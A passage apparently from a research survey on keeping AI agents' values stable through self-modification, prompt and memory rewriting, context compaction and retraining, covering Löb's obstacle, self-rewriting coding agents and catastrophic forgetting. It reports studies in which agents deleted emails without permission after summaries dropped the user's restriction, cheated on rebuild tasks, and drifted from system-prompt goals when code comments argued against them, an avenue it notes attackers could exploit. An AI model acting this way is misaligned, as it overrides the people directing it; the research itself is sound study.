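2. If T proves L, it proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because T can verify any proof that exists. So it proves P. T can itself carry out this argument, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Together with step 2, this gives □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves P.

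Suppose the dispatcher reasons in T and wants to hand over to a successor that also reasons in T and acts only after proving the action safe. The dispatcher knows that if the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the dispatcher needs □P → P, where P is "this action is safe" and □P is "T proves P". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. The dispatcher would therefore have to check all the successor's decisions in advance, which makes a cleverer successor pointless.

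Some changes avoid this problem. If a rewrite only makes a program run twice as fast, the agent can compare the old and new versions directly, without having to determine whether everything they prove is true.

An agent can also trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten handovers the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop.

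### Ways round the obstacle

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* discusses a toy version of the problem and includes a rule that avoids the need for general trust. The toy agent and its successors must always say yes to chocolate. The agent accepts a successor only if it can be proved in arithmetic that the successor always says yes to chocolate and accepts no further successor that the agent itself would reject.

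An exact copy passes because it accepts the same successors as the original. If the agent accepts Y, and Y accepts Z, then the agent would have accepted Z too. So every descendant, however remote, meets the original's standard, provided that what arithmetic proves is true. In effect, the proofs anchor each descendant to the original. The drawback is that the agent must reject a successor that can recognise more good candidates than it can.

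Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They look for conditions under which an agent doesn't want to change its own properties, and study *updateless* agents, which do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they observed anything.

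The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues assumes that outcomes depend only on how an agent behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. For every plan that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan at once and so has no later decisions to trust.

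An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. It would gain by modifying itself to press green both times. The theorem for such agents therefore has to assume that they never fail to coordinate in this way, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

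The paper then considers other assumptions. Under one of them, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't trigger another self-modification. This restriction simplifies the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that small changes are safer. The two theorems above also rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent may still make changes that seem neutral.

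Interest in proofs has revived as they have become easier to produce. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring each self-modification to come with a proof. If a fixed checker tests each change for one specific property, people can rely on the checker, and the agent doesn't have to establish that its own reasoning is sound. But the checker has to stay outside the agent's control, unlike the proof searcher in a Gödel machine.

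### Fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated and revertible

Schmidhuber also helped to develop an opposing programme. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) raise three objections to relying on proofs. First, a proof depends on assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always incomplete and partly wrong. Second, Löb's theorem makes an agent lose trust in its successors. Third, searching for provably good changes takes too long unless the designers supply extraordinarily powerful axioms. The three authors add that a system might perfectly optimise a utility function that was flawed from the start.

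They propose that an agent should learn from experience through many modifications that are:

- *fine-grained*, so that each one changes very little
- *additive*, so that new pieces join the old ones instead of overwriting them
- *tentative*, so that a new piece has little influence at first
- *rated over time*, as evidence about it accumulates
- *revertible*, so that the agent can remove what doesn't work

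The pieces, called granules, can predict what an action will lead to or work backwards from a goal to an action. When something unexpected happens, the agent adds granules that might explain it. At first, these are only allowed to make predictions. If the predictions come true often enough, the granules can start to influence what the agent does. If not, the agent eventually deletes them, and they never affect its behaviour. Steunebrink calls this a "backward-looking" proof of improvement.

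The objection about assumptions is a good one, since a proof can fail when an axiom is false, but tests also rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Schmidhuber points out in his earlier paper that axioms can express uncertainty about the environment, though they still have to cover the right range of possibilities. The objection about flawed utility functions also counts against any method that preserves values well, including anchoring.

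Steunebrink and colleagues give three reasons why adding a granule is safe: it is small, it starts with low confidence, and it captures a pattern that the agent has observed. Low confidence seems to contribute most of the safety. Even a change as large as installing a new route planner would be tentative and reversible if the dispatcher let the new planner make predictions for a month while the old one continued to direct the vans, and switched only if the new one did better.

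Small steps make faults easier to locate. If the new planner differs from the old one in twenty ways and deliveries get worse, going back to the old one throws away any improvements along with the fault. But small steps also make faults harder to detect. Suppose the dispatcher delivers about half its parcels on time and counts a difference as real if it is at least twice the standard error. It needs roughly 200 deliveries with each version to detect a drop of ten percentage points, and 20,000 to detect a drop of one. An agent that makes frequent small changes may never test any of them properly unless it also tests their combined effect against an older version. Testing the combination also matters because changes that each look beneficial may not be beneficial together, as happened with OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o.

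Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* requires only that changes can be tested and reversed, not that they are small. From time to time, it checks whether each surviving change has led to faster gains in reward, including through later changes it made possible, and undoes any that hasn't. One weakness is that the program being modified helps determine when the checks happen.

None of this directly tests values, because a granule is rated on how correctly it predicts, and "do not harm bystanders" makes no predictions. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore treat basic goals separately. People set and can update these goals, and the system can't delete them or modify the part of itself that generates subgoals. Its understanding of the goals can still drift, including its understanding of what counts as harm. The researchers want people to test that understanding regularly, including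 in situations where a task can barely be done without breaking a constraint, and to do so before the system becomes too powerful or capable of deception.

### Reverting a change and recovering a belief

Revertibility resembles the recovery postulate, except that the agent adds something and then removes it, rather than giving something up and then taking it back.

An agent can satisfy recovery without being able to revert. Suppose the dispatcher is committed only to telling the truth (t), then adds a commitment to keep promises (p), and later gives up p. If it ranks "p or t" no higher than p, the AGM rule for contraction makes it lose t as well, so it doesn't return to where it started. Recovery guarantees that it would regain t if it accepted p again, but that doesn't help if it no longer wants p.

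Restoring a saved copy avoids this problem, because it brings back the earlier state exactly, including any ties in the ranking that later messages couldn't restore. But it discards everything the agent has learned since. Deleting only the addition keeps the later learning, but that learning may depend on what the agent deleted. Suppose the dispatcher adopts a rule to serve customers who complain first, and spends a year building its timetables around that rule. If it then deletes the rule, the timetables will still favour the same customers. To undo the change fully, the dispatcher needs a record of what depended on the rule.

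### How coding agents choose among past versions

Recent programs that rewrite their own code keep many past versions. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent proposes a change to its own program and tests determine whether the result enters an archive. The system relies on tests rather than proofs. Later changes can branch off from older versions in the archive, so one bad change doesn't have to affect everything that follows.

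Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the highest-scoring version is often not the best one to build on. Their system keeps a tree of versions and rates each one by the combined test results of itself and all its descendants:

rating = tests passed ÷ tests attempted.

Suppose version A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while version B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 24 of 40. A scores higher on its own tests, but the ratings also count descendants' tests, so A gets 16/50, or 0.32, and B gets 28/50, or 0.56. The system will usually modify B next, but it chooses partly at random so that it sometimes modifies less promising versions too. On two coding benchmarks, these ratings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with a version's long-term potential for improvement. The measures that two earlier systems used had correlations of at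 most 0.44.

The archive keeps the original program at the root of the tree, so it is possible to go back, but the selection rule determines whether that happens. The system doesn't check how far later versions have moved from the original. Its utility function is the average success rate on the coding tasks, and it chooses the final version by test results. If one branch became careless about users' privacy and passed more tests as a result, the system would favour that branch.

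Some systems can change the selection process too. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making improvements can evolve. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that such systems need protection against drifting objectives. It recommends testing on held-out tasks, checking for lost abilities, isolating versions and being able to roll back.

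### The two-gate rule

Wang, Dorchen and Jin study how an agent can lose its ability to learn even as its test score rises. An agent may keep expanding the range of patterns it can fit, because each expansion improves its results on the data it has. Eventually it can fit almost anything, including noise, and can no longer use its data to tell which pattern is real. They measure this range by *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. They prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn if and only if there is an upper limit on the VC dimension of every family it could reach by modifying itself.

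Their rule accepts a change only if it passes two gates:

- *Validation:* the error on held-out data must fall by at least 2ε + τ compared with the previous version. Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the required improvement.
- *Capacity:* the new model must belong to a family whose VC dimension is below a cap, which the designers fix before they see the held-out data.

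Write R for the true error and M for the measured one. With high probability, every accepted change then satisfies

R(new) ≤ M(new) + ε ≤ M(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ.

So each change reduces the error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the agent can make. If the error starts at 0.40 and can't go below 0.30, and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most five changes.

The validation gate compares each version only with the last, but losses in accuracy can't add up because it rejects any version that is less accurate. Comparison with the previous version fails when the agent accepts small losses or when the test doesn't measure what is lost, so the second gate is necessary. In Wang, Dorchen and Jin's experiments, an agent without a cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for one that followed the rule.

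Neither gate tests values. An agent could pass both by becoming more accurate at predicting which customers will tolerate a lie while staying below the cap. Designers could add a gate for values by recording the original agent's choices in, say, 1,000 test situations and requiring every new version to match at least 950 of them. If the gate instead compared each version only with its predecessor and allowed five differences, 200 changes could alter every choice.

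## What happens when language-model agents edit their own instructions?

An agent built on a language model keeps many of its goals, rules and lessons as text that it can edit. Before each reply, the model reads its *context*, which includes its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has saved. If the agent changes a line of its instructions or notes, it may act differently next time, even though the model's weights stay the same. The agent can edit a single line or rewrite the whole text, so researchers can compare the two methods on the same model and tasks.

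### Notes that collapsed in one step

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for notes on how to do a task. It used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and file storage. One agent used an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

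Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. Under full rewriting, a piece of advice survives only if the model writes it down again. If each piece has a 99% chance of making it into the next version, about 55% of the advice would be left after 60 rewrites. The collapse in AppWorld was sudden, but the arithmetic is the same. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing nearly everything, the agent has about a 55% chance of getting through 60 rewrites without a collapse. In both cases the risk builds up over repeated rewrites, and an agent that rewrote its notes once would face only the 1% risk.

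Zhang and colleagues built a system that stores notes as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. The model plays three roles: it attempts a task, looks for lessons in the result, and turns those lessons into a few new items. An ordinary program then adds the items to the list. This merging is *deterministic* (the same edits always give the same list), and items that no edit mentions stay unchanged.

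To measure the effect of incremental updates, they ran their system on AppWorld's normal tasks with and without them. It completed 76.2% of the tasks with the updates and 67.3% without. About 70% of the improvement over having no notes therefore depended on editing item by item. The comparison is fairly clean because the rest of the system stayed the same, but it covers only one model and one benchmark.

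Itemised editing also preserves bad advice. In a test on labelling financial documents, the researchers had the model deliberately write harmful lessons. Accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step, but fell to 66.7% when it did so at every step, below the 70.7% of a model without notes. Unintentional mistakes can have a similar effect. When the agent updated its notes during the test without seeing the correct answers, it scored 67.3%, slightly below the 68.3% of the system that rewrites everything.

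These results measure knowledge of tasks, not values, and the method might suit values less well. The system can prune older and less useful items when the list gets too long. If the delivery dispatcher stored its commitments in such a list, "do not harm bystanders" might go months without helping to deliver a parcel and so become a candidate for pruning.

Values might also survive full rewriting better than task notes do, as honesty and curiosity did in the prompts that Stroganov's models rewrote. This is likely because a model tends to write such words anyway, whereas it can't reconstruct the details of an app once they are gone. If so, full rewriting mainly endangers the values that a model wouldn't write down without being told.

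### Are small edits enough?

Several systems from 2026 edit prompts in small patches. *SEPO* (2026) divides a prompt into an outline and a set of rules, each attached to one step of the outline. A patch usually revises one step, and a program then compares the old and new prompts and labels the changes. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) allows at most two edits in response to each problem. The paper reports that this limit led to steady refinement and preserved useful structure from earlier versions.

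But a small edit to the text can greatly change what the agent does. *Local Edits, Global Ripples* (2026) warns that "edit locality does not imply effect locality". Changing one instruction can alter which tools an agent calls, how it structures its work and how it checks the result. Parikh's axiom guarantees that a revision leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged, but a model that processes its whole prompt at once has no such guarantee.

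Patches can also conflict as they accumulate. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested this with an agent that handles customer service for a telephone company. The agent's instructions went through ten updates, each based on its failures in a new batch of 42 tasks. The mix of problems kept changing, so lessons from one batch might not suit the next.

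Their system stores the instructions as a network of small pieces, such as rules of conduct and facts about the business. Links show which piece supports another, makes it more specific or comes before it in a procedure. After each edit, a language model compares the changed pieces with their neighbours in the network, looking for contradictions and repetition, and repairs what it finds. Hsu and Lu compared this with the same network without these checks, and with plain text that a model edited in one pass. They measured the share of 66 new tasks that the agent solved three times out of three:

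| Method | Start | After 6 updates | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with checks | 0.091 | 0.530 | 0.594 | 0.661 |
| Network without checks | 0.091 | 0.458 | 0.303 | 0.248 |
| Plain text | 0.091 | 0.215 | 0.236 | 0.191 |

All three methods make incremental edits, so the table doesn't show whether patches beat full rewrites. But incremental editing didn't reliably preserve gains, since the agent without the checks lost more than half of its improvement between the sixth and tenth updates. The AGM postulates simply require a revised set to be consistent, whereas enforcing consistency here required more language-model calls. The full system made about six calls per update, compared with three without the checks and one for plain text. Hsu and Lu acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from this extra computation.

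### What summaries leave out

Agents also rewrite their context when a long job exceeds the number of tokens the model can read at once. The usual solution is *compaction*, in which a model summarises everything so far and the agent continues from the summary. This is a full rewrite of the context, including any instructions the user has given about how to behave.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a scripted message asked it to continue but didn't give permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's restriction. When the user's next message repeated the restriction, the number of sessions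 with deletions fell to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when it has just been reminded of it.

The researchers then built a larger test, ConPACT, for what they call *side constraints*, which are instructions that restrict how an agent does its task without changing the task itself. Many values work the same way. They inserted 15 such constraints into long conversations and records of agents at work, then had various programs compact the text. On average, only 17% of the constraints remained. Two programs that shorten text without writing a summary kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of those tested, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation.

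Constraints survived slightly more often when users called them important, repeated them or stated them near the end. Shorter conversations helped more. On one set of records, about 90% of constraints survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000. Constraints on how the agent should reach an answer or action survived least often with every program.

The loss can grow as summaries accumulate. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, and nothing restores a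 rule once it has been left out.

However, about one in three rules was still left by the tenth summary. Almost none would have been if every summary had dropped rules at the same rate as the first. Differences between models probably explain part of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some models also compact more often than others, so the later averages may partly reflect which models were still producing summaries.

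Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of what users had asked for. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 17%, because the two measure different things. More than a third of the requests described features of the product, and summaries lost only 6.2% of these. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets a feature may find it again in its own files, but it can't look up a request to leave something alone unless someone wrote it down.

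Ordinary tests would not reveal the loss either. In the same study, the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early, and therefore how often, the models compacted their context. An agent can keep doing its job well while losing the rules that limit how it may do that job. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat.

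Wang and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. A small model reads each message from the user, copies any constraint into a separate list, and attaches the list to every summary. Retention of constraints rose above 90% in all three settings. When the researchers asked the agent to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. The list works as an anchor because it comes from the user's original messages, not the latest summary. It would need a way to remove items, though, or the agent would keep obeying constraints the user had withdrawn.

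### Agents that revise their own values

Liang and colleagues come closest to testing what happens to values themselves. In one of their tasks, taken from a programming contest, a program must draw a polygon on a map of fish, enclosing as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. A coding agent had 15 sessions to improve such a program, guided by a short statement of values.

They tested four statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" favours bold changes, and "conservation" favours small, proven ones. "Enhancement" is about beating records, and "transcendence" is about being useful to everyone. There were also two control groups, one given a placebo about birdsong and the smell of rain, and the other a sentence telling the agent that it had no values.

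In the main experiment, the researchers restored the original statement before every session, which is about as strict as anchoring can be. In a variant, they let the agent edit the statement at each session and keep its changes. The table gives the average final score over ten runs:

| Statement | Fixed | Revised by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
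| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Highest minus lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 |

The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to a third of its original size. Openness still ranked first among the four value statements and conservation last, but agents that began with openness no longer did detectably better than those that began with no values. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

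So repeated revision largely removed what made the values distinctive, at least in their effect on the score. One plausible reason is that all the agents used the same model and learned from the same task, so their edits were similar. A statement that fills up with advice about polygons also has less room for its original message. The researchers didn't try the revised statements on a different task, so it is unclear whether the agents would still have favoured bold or cautious choices there.

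The paper also doesn't specify how the agents made their edits, only that an agent "can edit its values each iteration", which could mean changing a word or replacing the whole statement. The experiment therefore shows what repeated revision can do, but not whether small edits have a larger or smaller effect than full rewrites.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of the effect of a single full rewrite. The researchers prepared three new versions of the openness statement that were meant to keep its commitments. One expressed them as rules, one as outcomes to weigh up and one as traits of character. Agents with these versions scored 559,659, 561,063 and 566,676, all below the original's 571,927. The first two differences are statistically significant. A single rewrite therefore lowered the score by between about 5,000 and 12,000 points, compared with about 15,000 when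 agents revised the statement themselves over 15 sessions.

That difference suggests that rewording the same values can change what an agent does, but it is weak evidence. The new versions were longer than the original, so their length may have mattered as well as their wording. They were also supposed to preserve the commitments, while the agents were free to change them.

None of these experiments compares piecemeal editing with full rewriting of a value statement, although the methods for doing so exist. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same statement and the same number of chances to revise it. One group would propose changes to single items, which a program would merge into the statement, and the other would rewrite the whole statement each time. Both groups and an agent with the original statement would then face the same choices, on tasks unlike those the groups had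 trained on. A third group that rewrote its statement only once would help separate the effect of full rewriting from the effect of repetition.

### When conduct changes but the instructions don't

An agent can drift from its goal even if nobody edits its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models trade stocks in a simulation. The system prompt instructed the models to maximise profit, but they also received news and stakeholder messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually shifted towards reducing emissions, while newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

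The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, with its record of trades and messages in their context. The system prompt still told them to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before they answer resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently stuck to the goal. In a harder test with a longer history, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

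Some of this drift was closer to inertia, because the measure depends on which stocks an agent holds. In the harder test, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Unclear instructions also contributed. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only after the researchers told it explicitly to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held.

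Menon and colleagues also tried the reverse. After 15 steps of maximising profit, they changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The record of their earlier actions influenced these two models more than their new instructions did. An agent may therefore stop acting on a value statement that has been preserved word for word, or keep acting on one that has been replaced.

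The direction in which an agent drifts may depend on values it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 requests and a file of instructions with one rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. In one case, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check on payments. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was performing the check in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments contained arguments for speed, the model showed no comparable drift.

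When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were instructed to pass on personal data without removing names, they almost always obeyed until comments in the code raised privacy concerns. Then they often began to anonymise the data. Grok Code Fast 1 was initially instructed to protect privacy, but comments about the usefulness of the data led it to stop.

Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can add comments to the code could exploit this, for example by inventing a security concern to stop an agent from following a legitimate instruction. They did little to test what causes the drift, and their rules were somewhat contrived. If GPT-5 mini does hold security as a value in its weights, it moved away from the rule in its instructions but closer to what its training had taught it, so whether it drifted depends on which of the two is taken to represent its values.

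## Why does new training erase what a neural network learned before?

Everything a neural network has learned, including any values, depends on one shared set of weights. Training on something new changes those weights even if they also support earlier learning, so it can erase that learning. When an agent edits its instructions, someone can compare the old text with the new to see which lines were removed, but a neural network has no lines to compare.

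During training, a *loss* measures how wrong the network's answers are on a batch of examples. The *gradient* is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so each step goes the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the new examples

Here η, the *learning rate*, sets the size of the step. The formula has no term for the old task, so it doesn't measure whether a step that improves the new answers also ruins the old ones.

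Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) showed this forgetting with images of handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They made several equally hard tasks by shuffling the same images' pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Once training switched to the second task, the network got worse at the first, and it kept getting worse as training went on and further tasks followed.

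*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a network can forget even when a single solution would fit all its tasks.

### Two weights and two tasks

Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b. It has finished learning an old task at (0, 0), and its loss on that task is

½(10a² + 0.1b²).

The old task is therefore 100 times as sensitive to a as to b. A new task requires a + b = 1, with loss ½(a + b − 1)². This loss has the same gradient for both weights, so training moves them equally, to (0.5, 0.5).

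| Solution to the new task | Distance from (0, 0) | Loss on the old task |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.26 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Both solutions are perfect for the new task. Training finds the one that changes the weights least, but that solution does about 25 times as much damage to the old task as the other. Whether a change is small depends on the measure, as it did with preferences and prompt edits.

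The number of steps makes no difference here. With η = 0.5, a single step takes the network from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). With η = 0.01, it needs about 230 steps to get within 1% of the same point. Taking smaller steps does not preserve performance on the old task any better, because the old task plays no part in calculating a step of either size.

### Keeping the old data

The simplest remedy is to include the old task in the training loss. In *joint training*, the network learns from old and new examples mixed together. In *replay*, it learns the tasks one after another, but developers store examples from earlier tasks and mix them into later training.

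In the example, joint training minimises the sum of the two losses and ends near (0.01, 0.90), where the old loss is only 0.04 and performance on the new task is slightly short of perfect. The network reaches this point from any starting weights, so developers could discard the old weights, restart from random ones, and still get a network that performs better on the old task than one trained from (0, 0) on new data alone.

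Joint training minimises the total loss across all tasks directly. If it finds the true minimum, no sequence of updates can achieve a lower total, so it sets an upper limit on the overall performance of methods that learn tasks in sequence. In practice, training may not find that minimum, and a sequential method might still do better on one task.

A full retrain is a complete rewrite that replaces every weight, yet it can preserve more behaviour than a chain of updates, though only if the developers kept the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the memory needed to replay old data grows with the number of tasks, and the data may also be private. It is also hard to know which data to keep in order to preserve values. Suppose a network has learned from thousands of past deliveries to dispatch vans safely, and its developers save one in a hundred for replay. If that sample contains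 no flooded roads, replay won't directly reinforce the network's caution about them.

### Springs on the important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation*, the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, protects an old task without storing its data. After task A, it records the weights θ* and estimates the importance Fᵢ of each one. While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

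where L_B is the loss on task B and λ sets how much the old task counts. The added term works like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. Fᵢ comes from the *Fisher information*, which near a minimum equals the second derivative of the old loss. It measures how steeply that loss rises when the weight moves.

In the example, the second derivatives are 10 for a and 0.1 for b. With λ = 1, the penalty equals the old loss, so the method reaches the same point as joint training without using any old examples. The match is exact only because the old loss is a simple sum of squares.

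Equally stiff springs would help much less. They keep a and b equal, so they can protect the old task only by stopping a + b short of 1. If both springs have stiffness 10, a and b each stop at about 0.08. The old loss is then 0.035, but a + b is only 0.17.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with the shuffled digits. Equally stiff springs reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while springs weighted by importance let it learn the second task and keep the first. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn and scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level). The network learned to play several games with the springs, but without them its total score stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game at a time.

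These importance weights resemble an entrenchment ordering, because both direct change towards whatever the agent can best afford to lose. The resemblance has limits:

- Entrenchment ranks sentences, whereas Fᵢ belongs to a single weight, which may contribute to many behaviours and express none of them.
- In a conflict between two commitments, an AGM agent gives up the less entrenched one and can keep the other intact. A spring only makes movement costly, so enough pressure from the new task will shift even the most important weight.
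- Fᵢ measures how sensitive the old task was to a weight, as judged from the old data. A weight that matters only in rare emergencies can look unimportant if the data contained no emergencies.

The method also scores each weight separately, which can mislead because it ignores how the weights interact. Ranking the delivery dispatcher's commitments one by one has the same problem. If the old loss were 5(a − b)², moving both weights to 0.5 would give a loss of 0, but adding the separate scores would give a predicted loss of 2.5.

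### Which measure of change predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that does predict forgetting. They first compared two ways to train a model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers from an outside source. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it produces its own answers and learns to give the rewarded ones more often.

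They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on whether the answer or action succeeded. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks, such as general knowledge and coding, and the robot on opening and closing drawers. The balance between learning and forgetting varies with each method's settings, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. As the RL models improved on the new task, their old abilities hardly changed. The supervised models lost old abilities as they improved, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses. Supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

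To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough to train to completion. A network first learned from images of digits and clothing, then trained only on the digits. An answer counted as correct if it had the same parity as the digit shown, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4, and the network could get a perfect score in many different ways. The researchers measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothes.

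The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

The sum is over all possible answers y. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² in the digit task |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to trained | 0.96 |
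| KL divergence from trained to original | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

Some networks changed their weights a lot and forgot little, while others did the reverse. Weighting the changes by Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, predicted forgetting better, but still much less accurately than KL divergence did. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates.

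### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Suppose that the original network, shown a 4, gives the answer "4" a probability of 0.4, each other even digit 0.1 and each odd digit 0.04. To become perfect, it has to move the 0.2 on odd digits to even ones. The closest way to do this is to multiply the probability of every even digit by 1.25, which gives 0.5 for "4" and 0.125 for each of the others. The divergence from the original is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22. One of the supervised runs instead taught the network to answer "0" to every even digit. That is also always correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. (Both figures run from the new distribution to the old, because the other direction is infinite when an answer's probability falls to zero.)

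Rescaling keeps the correct answers in their old order of probability, much as Darwiche and Pearl's first postulate keeps situations that fit a message in their old order. RL tends towards this result because it samples the network's own answers, so it mostly reinforces correct answers that the network already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, RL ends at the fully correct policy closest to the original. Neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions, so the proof explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

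How much a network forgot depended more on the distribution it reached than on the algorithm used to train it, at least in the small digit task. The strongest evidence is a supervised run in which the researchers calculated the correct answers with the smallest KL divergence from the original network and used them as training examples. The network forgot even less than under RL. Another network, trained by supervision to copy an RL-trained one, matched its teacher on both tasks.

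Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the more a training step changed the network's answers to digits, the more directly it tended to point towards worse performance on clothes. This connects forgetting to how much each step changes behaviour, but they didn't test whether many small steps do less harm than a few large ones that end in the same place.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the largest Llama model learned an arithmetic game, supervised training raised its score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. RL raised the score by 60.4 points, and performance on the other tasks improved slightly. Supervised training with a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, caused less forgetting,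 but partly because the models learned less, even with more passes through the data.

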